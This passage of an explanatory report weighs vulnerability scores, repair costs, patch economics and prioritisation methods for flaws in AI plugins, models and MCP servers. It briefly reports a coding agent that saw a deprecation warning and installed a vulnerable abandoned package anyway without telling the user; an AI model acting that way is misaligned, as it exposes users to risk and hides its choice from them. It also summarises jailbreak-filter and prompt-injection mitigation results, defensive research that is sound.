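However, the published Hadoop score doesn't match the published counts. The flaw affected 228 projects directly (618 releases) and 154 indirectly (321 releases), and its longest chain had seven steps. By this report's own arithmetic, putthese numbers and the full size of Maven into the formula gives about 9, not the published 7.35. Leaving out depth still gives 8.0, and using Maven's smaller size in 2016 would widen the gap. The counts and the score may come from different snapshots, but until the difference is explained, the call tracing deserves more trust than the score.

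The score is also a bad way to track progress, because it uses shares and so can fall when nobody has fixed anything. If Maven doubled in size while every affected project stayed exposed, the formula would lower the Hadoop flaw's score from about 9 to 7.6. This doesn't affect a ranking made on a single day, because every flaw has the same denominators. Like a plain count of products, the score also ignores harm.

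Ruan and colleagues set the weights by judgement and didn't check whether high scores predict real attacks or harm. They expect the method to work for other languages, including Python, which most AI software uses. Plugins would be harder because tracing calls can miss code that a program selects while it is running. Users typically name mcp-remote in a configuration file without importing it, so call tracing would find few of them.

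### Two scores that add context

Sheikh, Khatik and colleagues (2026), in *RiskBridge*, combine the established tools with a company's own priorities. One part of their system forecasts exploitation:

ZDES = 0.35 × EPSS + 0.3 × CVSS/10 + 0.2 × (1 − KEV) + 0.15 × recency

KEV is 1 for a listed flaw and 0 otherwise. The mcp-remote flaw scores between 0.76 and 0.91, depending on how recent it is considered to be (own arithmetic, using its November EPSS score and assuming it is still unlisted). A second index adds the importance of the affected system and the effort of patching. The system then searches for the smallest set of patches that covers the flaws and compares options by risk reduced per hour of work.

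RiskBridge's reported precision for its top three flaws was 1.00, compared with 0.82 for a commercial product and 0.64 for CVSS alone. It also removed 4.7 units of risk per hour, compared with 3.9 for the commercial product. But Sheikh and colleagues don't state how many flaws they tested, and the figures for CVSS alone differ between two of their tables. They also use the KEV catalogue both as an input to the ranking and as the record of which flaws attackers exploited, so the ranking was partly based on the same data used to test it.

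Its urgency rules also contain a mistake. Any KEV-listed flaw is "urgent", while a flaw is "high" only if it is KEV-listed and has an EPSS score above 0.3. Every flaw that qualifies as "high" is therefore already "urgent", so the middle category stays empty.

RiskBridge may still help a company like the retailer work out which of its own systems matter most. But it has no input for products outside the company, so a plugin's maintainer or a public coordinator couldn't use it to measure the plugin's reach.

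OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has proposed a score for AI agents called AIVSS. Its 2025 draft, version 0.5, rates an agent from 0 to 1 on ten factors, such as how independently it acts, which tools it controls and whether it works with other agents. The draft averages the total with the CVSS score and multiplies the result by a factor for current threats. If that factor is 1, mcp-remote's CVSS score of 9.6 becomes 7.8 in a hypothetical agent with a total of 6, and 6.3 in a simpler one with a total of 3. AIVSS usefully refines h, the harm in one product. The factor for working with other agents also partly covers contagion, but it can't distinguish an agent with five contacts from one with 5,000. The draft weights the ten factors equally, which is a judgement that isn't based on attack data.

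### Flaws that never get a score

CVSS, EPSS, the KEV catalogue, LEV and SSVC all rely on CVE numbers, so a flaw without one is usually missing from all of them. Most unwanted behaviour in model weights has no CVE number. He and colleagues deliberately kept prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads) separate from the software flaws in their dataset. A jailbreak that works on dozens of models built from one base has no EPSS score, so a ranking by EPSS would omit it rather than place it low.

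Malicious packages are another gap, because registries often remove them without anyone requesting a CVE number. Exceptions include the backdoor planted in the compression software xz-utils, which received the number CVE-2024-3094 and appears in one of RiskBridge's case studies. But a worm like Shai-Hulud can infect hundreds of packages faster than anyone could number and score them.

OX Security's research on MCP led to CVEs for individual products, but none for the disputed design they share. Each CVE is scored for one product, so a coordinator sorting by score would see many separate problems instead of one common source. The flaw in the TypeScript kit, by contrast, has a single CVE covering every project that inherited it. The number of CVEs therefore doesn't show how many products a flaw affects either.

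Abandoned plugins get CVE numbers, but the CVSS score is the same whether a maintainer can release a fix tomorrow or left the project years ago. Vulnerability records can also fail to show that a fix exists. MITRE's record for mcp-remote links to the patch, but Genevois Informatique reports in its copy that the vendor has provided no fix or workaround.

### Why keep using them?

The strongest argument for the established scores is that they exist for almost everything. EPSS version 5 covers more than 318,000 flaws, and its scores are free to look up. Ruan and colleagues' analysis took an average of 5.2 hours per flaw, not counting downloads, and the slowest took 54 hours. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* argues that security vendors use EPSS because a reliable forecast is expensive to build and this one is free. The company has an interest in that argument, but the long list of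 products that include EPSS supports it.

The scores also complement one another. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* recommends combining CVSS and EPSS with lists of exploited flaws from several sources, because KEV alone is incomplete. This is good advice for a company that only wants to protect its own systems, because it already knows which of its products contain the flaw, and the number of other companies exposed makes little difference to what it should patch first.

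Maintainers and coordinators do need to know which shared component matters most, but they have no tested score to switch to. Nobody has shown that ranking flaws by reach would have prevented more harm than ranking them by EPSS, so dropping EPSS would replace a partly validated forecast with an unvalidated one. It makes more sense to judge urgency by the scores, then use reach to choose among flaws that look equally urgent, such as the 14 critical ones in He and colleagues' dataset. Flaws listed in KEV should normally come first, and no flaw should go to the back of the queue because it lacks a score.

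Multiplying EPSS by reach is risky because the result equals the expected harm only if attackers who use a flaw at all use it against every product that contains it. That is plausible for a worm or an automated scan, but much less so for a flaw like mcp-remote's, where each victim first has to connect to a hostile server.

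## Why is the same flaw cheap to fix in one place and costly in another?

A team that ranks flaws by urgency and reach still has to find out what each repair costs and who bears the cost. Somebody makes the fix once, and then every downstream product may have to install it:

total cost = cost of making the fix + number of products × cost of installing it in each

Suppose, hypothetically, that a maintainer needs 20 hours to fix a serving library, and each of the 1,000 products that use it needs three hours of work to install and test the new release. The whole repair takes 3,020 hours. If a company that hosts a model spends 400 hours building a filter, its customers install nothing, so the total is 400 hours. The library fix takes more than seven times as much work overall, even though writing it takes one-twentieth as long as building the filter.

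### What each kind of fix costs

| Fix | Who pays | What may break | Must downstream users act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library release | The maintainer, then every user who tests it | Code that relied on the old behaviour | Yes, unless it updates itself |
| Replaced model file | The file's owner, then anyone with a copy | Code that expects the old format | Yes, if they stored or fine-tuned it |
| Filter on a hosted model | The provider, on every request | Legitimate requests | No |
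| Small safety patch to a model | The developer | Answers the patch wasn't meant to change | Only if they run the model themselves |
| Full retraining | The developer, then anyone who fine-tuned the old model | Potentially any behaviour | Yes, if they run or fine-tuned it |
| Changed protocol | The standard's maintainers, then client and plugin developers | Products that need the old behaviour | Usually |

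*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers. The 41 fixes changed an average of 203.6 lines of code across 5.5 functions and 3.3 files, though a few large rewrites could account for much of that. Nineteen fixes replaced the unsafe code with a safer design, 17 cleaned the input and two isolated the plugin. The other three removed the feature, which saves the maintainer work but leaves users without it.

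Replacing a model file takes its owner little effort, but owners of fine-tuned versions have to convert their own files too, as with the 20 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier.

A hosted filter reaches every customer at once, but it uses computing power on each request and sometimes refuses a harmless one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. On a service with a million requests a day, that would mean about 3,800 more refusals daily (own arithmetic).

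Shi and colleagues tested a mitigation for plugins that nobody can or will repair. The mitigation adds security warnings to the description a model reads before using a tool, then makes the model review each planned call. They tried 792 attack prompts on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded at least once.

| Description the model reads | Without the review | With the review |
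|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 3.2% |
| General warning | 28.4% | 1.5% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Warning about the likely flaw | 9.1% | 0.1% |

The review provides most of the benefit, but it requires an extra model turn each time. Even a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general one, which suggests that the warnings work partly by making the model more cautious. A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate calls, but the researchers measured only attacks, so we can't tell from their results how often that happens.

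*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes a short learned prefix that steers a model towards safer behaviour. It adds only 0.003 per cent to the model's parameters, or about 210,000 for a model with seven billion (own arithmetic). The researchers report that the model stayed fluent and that the prefix improved its safety about as much as a newer, safer version would have. The prefix is closer to a mitigation than to a patch, because the original weights keep the flaw and anyone who runs the model without the prefix gets the old behaviour.

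The cost of fixing a flaw by retraining depends on which stage of training has to be repeated. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, the full training took 2.788 million GPU hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. The last stage, which teaches the model to follow instructions and behave well, took only 5,000 of those hours, or about $10,000. These figures leave out staff, research and failed runs, and they come from one older model. Even so, correcting a flaw by repeating only the last stage takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to start again.

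Customers of a hosted model don't have to install the fix, but they still have to check the result. Shelby (2026) warns in *The AI Resilience Gap* that when a provider changes the underlying model, a service can keep answering on time while its answers get worse. Monitoring only for outages would miss this. If each of the 1,000 customers in the example spent half an hour retesting, the total work for the filter would rise from 400 hours to 900.

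### Do the fixes hold?

A fix that fails has to be made and installed again. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects used to build and run language models. Only 300 had a fix, and 24 of those fixes (8 per cent) didn't work properly and led to 34 further vulnerabilities.

Nearly half of these 58 linked cases involved file-path flaws, which let someone reach files outside the permitted folder. MLflow, a tool for managing models, had a check for unsafe paths that missed some ways of writing them, and the revised check missed others. In LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, developers responded to a code-execution flaw by blocking code with certain patterns, but a later report showed a way round the block. Both repairs relied on recognising bad input and left the dangerous operation in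 place.

The true failure rate is probably higher than 8 per cent, because there had been little time to test the newest patches when the study ended. Shi and colleagues found a similar rate for MCP servers, where four of the 41 fixes (9.8 per cent) left the flaw exploitable. When flaws with no fix are included in the total, 52 per cent of Wang and colleagues' vulnerabilities and 70 per cent of Shi and colleagues' had a fix that wasn't known to have failed (own arithmetic).

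These rates are a reason to put more time into the upstream repair. In the library example, a failed patch means another 3,020 hours of work. If 20 more hours of testing cut the chance of failure from 8 to 4 per cent, they would save about 120 hours on average, nearly all of it other people's time.

Maintainers of MCP servers respond unevenly to flaws. Shi and colleagues judged that maintainers gave high priority to 33 of the 53 flaws and fixed another eight with low priority. In nine cases the maintainers replied but didn't fix the flaw, and in three they never replied. Repairs took 37.3 days on average. The unfixed flaws had already been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended.

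A maintainer can also fix a flaw without telling users. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenCode, a popular coding agent, that let a malicious MCP server run code on a developer's Windows machine. Pillar Security reported it at the end of August 2026. Anomaly, which makes OpenCode, replied a month later that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model, the dangers it commits to defending against. It still released a fix on 28 September, but with no CVE number or security advisory. Omitting these saved Anomaly some work, but scanners that rely on CVE numbers can't alert users to update.

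### One change upstream, or many downstream

The MCP dispute is about which layer of software should be responsible for the fix. OX Security's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool in which a user's input could reach the command that starts a plugin. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they first suspected an adapter from LangChain, the framework company, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's official library underneath. A check in GPT Researcher, the adapter or the library could have stopped the attack on GPT Researcher, but only a check in the library could also have covered products that don't use LangChain.

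The disputed part is STDIO, the transport by which an application starts a plugin as a program on the same machine. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists the four changes OX wanted:

- Applications would start plugins only from a declared manifest, not from any command they receive.
- The libraries would block high-risk programs by default.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using launch arguments that can change.
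- Marketplaces would require security manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

A manifest rule or a list of permitted commands in the official libraries would protect a downstream product only after its developers adopted the new library. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* therefore goes too far in arguing that either change would instantly protect every downstream project. A list of permitted commands also wouldn't be a complete fix, since one of the flaws OX found was a way around such a list in Upsonic, an agent framework.

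Anthropic told OX that this was not a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* that Anthropic also considers STDIO a secure default and believes developers are responsible for cleaning the input. Anthropic revised its security guidance to urge caution with STDIO, but AI Central's *Logistics Around the Model* says the protocol's behaviour stayed the same.

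The permission argument works for a coding tool that shows the user a change and waits for approval, but not for products that let outsiders' text reach the launch command. OX says its attack on Windsurf needed no user interaction. Compatibility is a better argument for Anthropic, although in the published exchange it came from an outsider, Jake Moore of the security company ESET. He told ITPro that the refusal suggests a fix would be hard to make without breaking functionality. A strict manifest rule would indeed break products whose users enter their own launch commands.

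The "dangerous mode" switch looks like the best trade-off of the four. Products that need the old behaviour could turn the switch on, and the others would be safer by default, as with the model-loading safeguards that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

In OX's April 2026 list of ten affected downstream products, three had patches, one had a warning, and the other six had no fix yet. The list gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, so it contains nine distinct numbers, not the ten that OX claims. There is also reason to be cautious about OX's exposure counts, because the company sells tools that detect this flaw and benefits when the problem looks large.

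### Four agents with one flaw

Plugin4Shell is a flaw in how coding agents handle pinned plugins, and nobody argued that the behaviour was intended. Developers can pin a plugin to lock it to a version that someone has reviewed. In May 2026, the security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore replace the reviewed code with hostile code, and in some agents automatic updates would deliver it.

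The missing step is a final comparison between the code on the machine and the version on the pin. AIR told all four vendors in June. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* gives their responses as of 18 September 2026:

| Agent | Vendor's response | What users have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 | Update |
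| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | Update |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix | Limit or remove plugins |
| Gemini CLI | Google retired the product without a fix | Move to Antigravity, its newer agent |

These are the latest reported positions, so a Copilot user should check the current release notes before assuming that the gap is still open.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, responded that its hosting service blocks the trick the attack relies on. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, AIR's researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. GitHub's protection therefore covers only the plugins it hosts. A marketplace can't protect the others, because the faulty check runs inside the agent.

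Google could have repaired Gemini CLI instead of retiring it. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* reports that Google fixed an earlier flaw in the product in four weeks, between 27 June and 25 July 2025. Retiring the product means Google no longer has to maintain it, but every user now has to change tools, and anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI stays exposed.

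AIR claims that a test plugin it built spread to more than 26,000 agents, and that attackers had taken over 925 other add-ons used by 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own counts, and AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. The counts come from separate research, so they don't measure how many people Plugin4Shell harmed.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code but declined to fix the one in MCP. It controls Claude Code, and the users harmed by that flaw are its own customers. An MCP fix would have mostly benefited other companies' products, while Anthropic would have faced the complaints about anything that broke. The flaws themselves also differ, so incentives may not fully explain the two decisions.

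### Four possible fixers, none obliged to act

Glow Labs, the research arm of another security company, found coding agents installing abandoned MCP servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes sessions in which a developer asked for a plugin for a service such as GitHub and the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server, even though GitHub maintains its own. In 98 per cent of the sessions studied, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from the model's training data. Glow studied only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server, so the figure doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

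Glow reported four high-severity flaws in these servers. The worst, in a server for controlling a web browser, could let an attacker run any command on the developer's machine. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope, saying they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated. In one session, an agent saw a deprecation warning and installed the package anyway, without telling the user.

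Glow had seen no attacks on these flaws. It counts more than 17.3 million downloads of the abandoned packages since July 2025, but one user or automated system can download a package many times.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a vulnerability researcher at Glow, named four groups that could help. Companies that make coding agents could block abandoned servers or warn about them, but each would protect only its own users. Model developers could correct what their models have learned, but Cohen considers this too expensive to be likely. The packages' owners could repair the code, which is the only fix that would protect people who keep using the servers. Security companies could intercept the installation before it runs, which many agents already allow. Glow is one of these companies, and its customers would pay for the protection.

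The npm registry can't easily step in either. Its rules let an owner remove a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, has one owner and has no public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in a week and six owners. The rule prevents an owner from suddenly breaking other people's software, but it also keeps the most popular abandoned packages available. npm removes malware, but Cohen found no case of it removing a package for being vulnerable.

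### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose, using invented figures, that a patch would cost a maintainer 50 but save the maintainer 10 and users 500. Patching would leave the maintainer and users 460 better off in total, but the maintainer would lose 40, so a maintainer who counts only their own costs and savings doesn't patch.

Users could make up the difference. If there are 1,000 of them and each stands to lose 0.5, a contribution of just over 0.04 each would be enough. But every user gets the patch whether or not they contribute, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Users also may not know one another, or even know that they use the component.

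Companies that deploy AI have a similar problem among themselves. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal study companies whose precautions stop direct attacks but not attacks that arrive through an unprotected partner. A precaution is then worth its cost c to a company only if

c < p(1 − q)ᵐL

where p is the chance of a direct loss without the precaution, q is the chance that any one unprotected partner passes on a compromise, m is the number of such partners, and L is the loss. The factor (1 − q)ᵐ is the chance that no partner causes the loss anyway, which would have wasted the money.

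Suppose 11 companies have agents that exchange messages, with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 500 and a patch that costs 50. The patch is worth 100 to a company if the other ten have patched, so it patches, but only 35 if none of them has, so it doesn't. Both outcomes are stable, and the group can get stuck with nobody patching even though every company would prefer that they all patched.

About 36 in subsidies, less than the cost of one patch, is enough to get all 11 companies to patch. The first company needs about 15 to cover the gap between the patch's cost and its value to the company, the second needs 11, the third 7 and the fourth 2. Once those four have patched, the patch is worth more than its cost of 50 to each of the other seven, so they need no subsidy.

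The incentive reverses if a patch also blocks attacks from partners. Each company that patches then lowers the risk for the rest, which gives them less reason to patch. Terrence August and Tunay Tunca analyse this case in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006), where users ignore the danger that their unpatched copies create for others. For software that a vendor sells, a rebate for users who patch works best when the security risk and the cost of patching are both high. If either is low, it is better to leave the choice to users. For free software, a tax on use usually works best, though a rebate is better when risk and patching cost are both low.

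*Security Patch Management* (2008), by Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Jun Zhang, models one vendor and one customer. The vendor chooses how often to release patches and the customer how often to install them, and total losses are lowest when the two schedules match. Without coordination they may differ. For example, a vendor might release monthly while its customer updates quarterly to save on testing. In the model, the vendor can bring the schedules together by sharing the customer's installation cost. Liability alone can't do so unless they already match, because it shifts some of the damage from the customer to the vendor and so gives the customer less reason to install patches quickly.

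### Which remedy fits which component?

**Funded maintenance** suits abandoned plugins best. If a foundation, or a group of companies that depend on the package, pays someone to write the patch, thousands of users don't have to change their behaviour. In the invented example, a payment of just over 40 would save users 500. Whoever writes the patch also needs the right to publish it under the existing name, because a corrected copy under a new name wouldn't reach people or agents that keep installing the old one. The six owners of the old GitHub server would therefore have to cooperate.

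**Subsidies for users** make more sense when a patch exists but is expensive to install, as with a serving library that every customer has to test. The sponsor needs to know who the users are. This is realistic for a paid product but much harder for plugins that an agent installs on its own, which Glow found are often missing from a company's software inventory. The tax that August and Tunca favour for free software has the same difficulty, because anyone can download a public package without an account.

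Liability can push a company to patch if it has money and controls the fix. With the figures above, making the maintainer pay just over 8 per cent of users' losses would make patching worthwhile. The same rule could drive a volunteer to abandon the project, leaving nobody to fix the flaw. It could also encourage quiet fixes like OpenCode's if an advisory might be used as evidence in court.

*To Patch or Not to Patch* (Nurse, 2025) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action against companies that failed to patch a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library. The agency cited Equifax, which agreed to a $700 million settlement after failing to patch a flaw and exposing the data of 147 million people. A similar threat would give the retailer a strong reason to track its plugins and remove abandoned ones, but it wouldn't produce a patch where none exists.

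Nurse cites research that vendors patch faster under pressure from legislation, but cautions that the research is old and that a rushed patch can itself do harm. A large customer can apply some of the same pressure without a new law by using contracts to require its vendors to fix flaws within a set time, but it can't do this with volunteers who have never signed a contract.

**Supervision of critical suppliers** is best suited to base models and cloud services, because a few large companies provide them. Shelby describes a British regime that lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the financial system, and a similar one in the EU. Commentators expect the British designations to include major AI and cloud providers. These rules exist mainly to keep services running, so a supervisor would have to add a requirement for security repairs, such as proof that a provider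 can replace a flawed model without disrupting the banks that use it. The rules also cover only finance, and they can't help with a package that has no maintainer, because no one is responsible for fixing it.

Neither remedy fits the MCP dispute well. Anthropic can afford a repair, and a court would have to decide whether the library's maintainers or the product's developers were at fault before holding either liable. Sharing the cost may be more practical. Companies that want the safer default could pay for compatibility testing across the official libraries, which would cover much of the cost of the change and test the claim that it would break too much.

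## How do you choose what to patch first when costs differ?

Once a team has estimated what each fix costs, it can divide the harm the fix would prevent by that cost and rank the fixes from highest to lowest. This takes only a few estimates, and the ranking is often good enough to act on. But it can be badly wrong when fixes overlap or depend on one another, or when attackers change their plans in response.

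### Benefit per unit of cost

Take a single product and a fixed period, such as a year. Attackers aim an exploit for the flaw at that product with some probability, e. The exploit works there with probability t, the transfer rate, which the reach formula called q. The fix blocks a share b of the exploits that would have worked. For a complete patch b is 1, and for a mitigation it is lower. The fix does nothing unless the product's owner installs it, which happens with probability u, the uptake. The harm from a compromise is h. Multiplying these together and adding up the products gives

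benefit of a fix = Σ e(p) × t(p) × b × u(p) × h(p), summed over every downstream product p

priority of a fix = benefit ÷ patch cost

This is the reach formula with three more factors in each term, divided by a cost. An EPSS score can help estimate e, but it covers exploitation anywhere in the world, so the figure for any one product should be lower.

The hours counted for a fix should include the time everyone spends installing it, so the total, like the benefit, depends on uptake. In the earlier example of a serving library, the fix took 20 hours to write and three hours to install in each of 1,000 products. If only a fifth of the products install it, the benefit falls by 80 per cent, but the work also falls, from 3,020 hours to 620, so the benefit per hour is only about 3 per cent lower. Low uptake is therefore a poor reason for a public coordinator to move such a fix down the list, although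 most products stay exposed. For a maintainer who counts only the 20 hours of writing, the benefit per hour falls by 80 per cent.

### Five fixes and a budget of 10

The figures in this example are invented. A coordinator can spend 10 units on five possible fixes. For now, we assume that every exploit works wherever attackers use it, every product installs every fix, and each compromise does one unit of harm.

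| Fix | Products | Exploit probability before and after | Cost | Compromises averted | Averted per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the base model | 100 | 0.2 to 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Filter the base model | 100 | 0.2 to 0.08 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Patch plugin A | 40 | 0.3 to 0 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Patch plugin B | 20 | 0.3 to 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Patch connector C | 10 | 0.6 to 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

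A coordinator who ranks by reach starts with the base model, because it is in the most products. Retraining it removes the flaw completely and averts 20 compromises, but uses the whole budget and leaves the plugins unpatched. Ranking by benefit per unit of cost puts plugin A and connector C first, followed by the filter and plugin B. Together, these four fixes avert 36 compromises and use 8 of the 10 budget units.

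Two cases with the same expected loss can differ in the risk of many products failing at once. If a single exploit works against all 100 products with the base model, an expected loss of 20 may be a one-in-five chance of losing all 100 together. Separate attacks on separate products could have the same average without ever causing a loss that large. A coordinator who worries more about simultaneous failures, for instance in hospitals with no backup system, can give each base-model compromise a higher value of h.

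### When the base model comes first

Suppose each compromise of a product with the base model does H units of harm, while compromises through the plugins and the connector still do one unit. Retraining then averts 20H units. The filter averts 12H, because it protects the same products. If a share u of the owners install the plugin and connector patches, those three avert 24u. Retraining is the better use of the budget when

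20H > 12H + 24u, which simplifies to H > 3u

If all owners install the other patches, retraining is the better choice only when the base-model products are more than three times as harmful to lose as the others. If half of owners install them, the threshold falls to one and a half times. If fewer than a third do, retraining is better even when all products are equally harmful to lose.

This assumes that everyone gets the retrained model, as they would if a provider hosted it. Some customers won't adopt it if they have to download it and repeat their own fine-tuning. If fewer than 60 per cent adopt it, a filter that covers every product prevents more harm than retraining, at less than a third of the cost.

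Ranking by ratio can also fail when harm is high. Suppose H is 4 and uptake is full. The filter averts 16 units of harm per unit of cost, so the coordinator chooses it first, and the remaining 7 units of budget aren't enough for retraining. The coordinator uses 5 of them on the two plugins and the connector, for a total of 72 units of harm averted, whereas retraining alone would have averted 80.

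It helps to compare the set chosen by ratio with the single most beneficial fix that fits the budget, and take the better of the two. When benefits add up, this guarantees at least half of the best possible total. If fixes are chosen in order of ratio until one doesn't fit, the chosen fixes plus that one avert at least as much harm as any set within the budget, because together they use more than the whole budget at the best available ratios. Either the chosen fixes or the one that didn't fit must therefore provide at least half of the best total, and the most beneficial single fix is at least as good as the one that didn't fit.

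### Fixes that need each other

The benefit of patching several components together often isn't the sum of the benefits of patching each one alone. Suppose attackers can compromise a product through its base model with probability 0.2, or through its plugin with probability 0.3. If the two attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44.

| Fixes installed | Chance of compromise | Gain |
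|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | |
| Model only | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Plugin only | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0 | 0.44 |

The two separate gains add up to 0.38, less than the 0.44 from installing both fixes. Each fix is worth more once the other is in place, because a product with only one fix can still be attacked through the other vulnerability. The benefit formula doesn't account for this. It values the fixes at 0.2 and 0.3, which is too high for either fix alone and, at 0.5 combined, too high for the pair.

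In the budget example, the error is too small to change the choice. If all 40 of plugin A's products also used the base model, the four cheaper fixes would prevent 33.6 compromises instead of 36, and retraining would prevent 17.6 instead of 20.

The error grows as the exploits become more reliable. Suppose 20 clinics each use two flawed plugins, and attackers have an independent 0.9 chance of getting in through each one. Patching one plugin averts only 1.8 compromises, but patching both averts 19.8. If each patch costs 2, a coordinator with a budget of 4 who judges patches one at a time will choose two unrelated patches that cost the same and avert 3 compromises each, for a total of 6 instead of 19.8.

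Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) found a similar effect when they simulated attacks on company networks. One security rule stopped gateway machines from opening connections outside their own group, and another stopped servers from opening connections to any other machine on the network. Neither rule made much difference by itself, but together they lowered the attacker's chance of success by an average of 15 percentage points.

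### Fixes that replace each other

The filter, by contrast, reduces the benefit of retraining. Retraining averts 20 compromises if it comes first, but only 8 more after the filter has cut the exploit probability to 0.08, so its benefit per unit of cost falls from 2 to 0.8. A cheap mitigation can therefore keep pushing the real repair to the bottom of the list.

If the budget grows to 15 units, the best plan is to retrain the model, patch both plugins and patch the connector, which averts 44 compromises. A coordinator who works down the original list buys the filter early. After the four cheaper fixes, only 7 units are left, which isn't enough for retraining, so the number of compromises averted stays at 36. The filter may still be worth buying as temporary protection, but its cost then counts toward the period before the retrained model is ready.

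Mathematicians call benefits with diminishing returns, like these, submodular. In symbols, if f(S) is the benefit of a set S, and T contains everything in S and possibly more, then for any further fix x

f(S with x) − f(S) ≥ f(T with x) − f(T)

The filter and the retraining satisfy this inequality. If it is always reversed, the benefit is supermodular, as with the clinic's two plugins.

Greedy selection repeatedly chooses whichever fix adds most at that moment. When benefits are submodular, no fix does harm and all fixes cost the same, the 63 per cent guarantee mentioned earlier applies. When costs differ, choosing by added benefit per unit of cost can do arbitrarily badly, because a small, cheap fix may use up just enough of the budget to exclude a large one. Taking the better of the greedy set and the best single fix restores a guarantee of about 32 per cent. Running the greedy method from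 every possible starting set of up to three fixes raises the guarantee to 63 per cent but takes far more computing.

Supermodular benefits have no such guarantee. In the clinic example, the coordinator gets 30 per cent of the possible benefit, and with more reliable exploits and more clinics that share could be arbitrarily close to zero. Most real lists contain both kinds of relationship, so the 63 per cent guarantee doesn't apply to them either.

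Guarantees matter little for a short list, because an ordinary computer can check every combination of fixes. Five fixes can be combined in 32 ways and 20 fixes in about a million. Someone with a longer list can treat two fixes that depend on each other as one item, with their combined cost and benefit, and then rank as before.

### What an outbreak costs

If compromised products can infect others, the benefit of a fix includes the infections it prevents. *The Cost of an Epidemic over a Complex Network* (Bose, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2013) models the cost of infections that can return after recovery. It assigns a fixed cost to each infected point in the network per time step and adds up these costs over the whole outbreak.

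Their general formula uses the full matrix of links. It becomes simple if every agent has the same number of contacts, n. Let α be the share of agents infected at the start, c the cost of one infected agent per step, β the chance of infecting each contact per step, and δ the chance of recovering. Then

expected cost per agent = αc / (δ − βn)

With the invented values n = 10, δ = 0.5 and β = 0.04, the cost is 10αc. A mitigation that lowers β to 0.03 halves the cost to 5αc, although it blocks only a quarter of transmissions. A second mitigation that lowers β further, to 0.02, reduces the cost to about 3.3αc, saving a third as much as the first. The same reduction in β therefore saves much more near the threshold than further below it.

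The formula works only below the threshold at which contagion sustains itself. Above it, the calculated cost is infinite. Below it, the formula tends to overstate the cost because it counts new infections of agents that are already infected. Bose and colleagues expect it to be most accurate when infection rates are low and no agent has vastly more contacts than the rest. They also add the cost of immunisation and calculate how many randomly chosen points to immunise for the lowest total cost.

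### Cutting a network into pieces

A coordinator may want to limit the size of the largest possible outbreak instead of the average cost of an outbreak. *Ensemble approach for generalized network dismantling* (2019) gives each point a removal cost and looks for the set of points with the lowest total removal cost whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than C points. This problem is NP-hard, so large networks need approximate methods.

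In the earlier network of two groups of ten agents joined by a bridge, the solution when C is 10 is to patch only the bridge. If an agent's removal cost equals its number of links, the bridge costs 2 and every other agent costs 9 or 10.

*Generalized Network Dismantling* (2018), the original paper, used this kind of cost, with each point's removal cost proportional to its current number of links. It also tested equal costs and found solutions comparable with or better than those of other methods. *Human Trafficking in Mexico* (2022), which applies the algorithm to a criminal network, describes its main steps. The algorithm combines the links and the removal costs into a matrix called a weighted Laplacian. It then uses the eigenvector for the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue to split the network in two. The points to remove are those that connect the two parts.

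The number of links may be a poor measure of what an agent costs to patch. A hub whose owner accepts automatic updates may be easier to patch than a hospital system with only three links and a long approval process. The method accepts any costs, so a coordinator can enter real estimates. It treats every agent in a piece of the network as equally important and assumes that an outbreak could reach all of them. It is best suited to a very infectious flaw, where the main hope is to confine the outbreak to one part of the network.

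### A curve instead of a single answer

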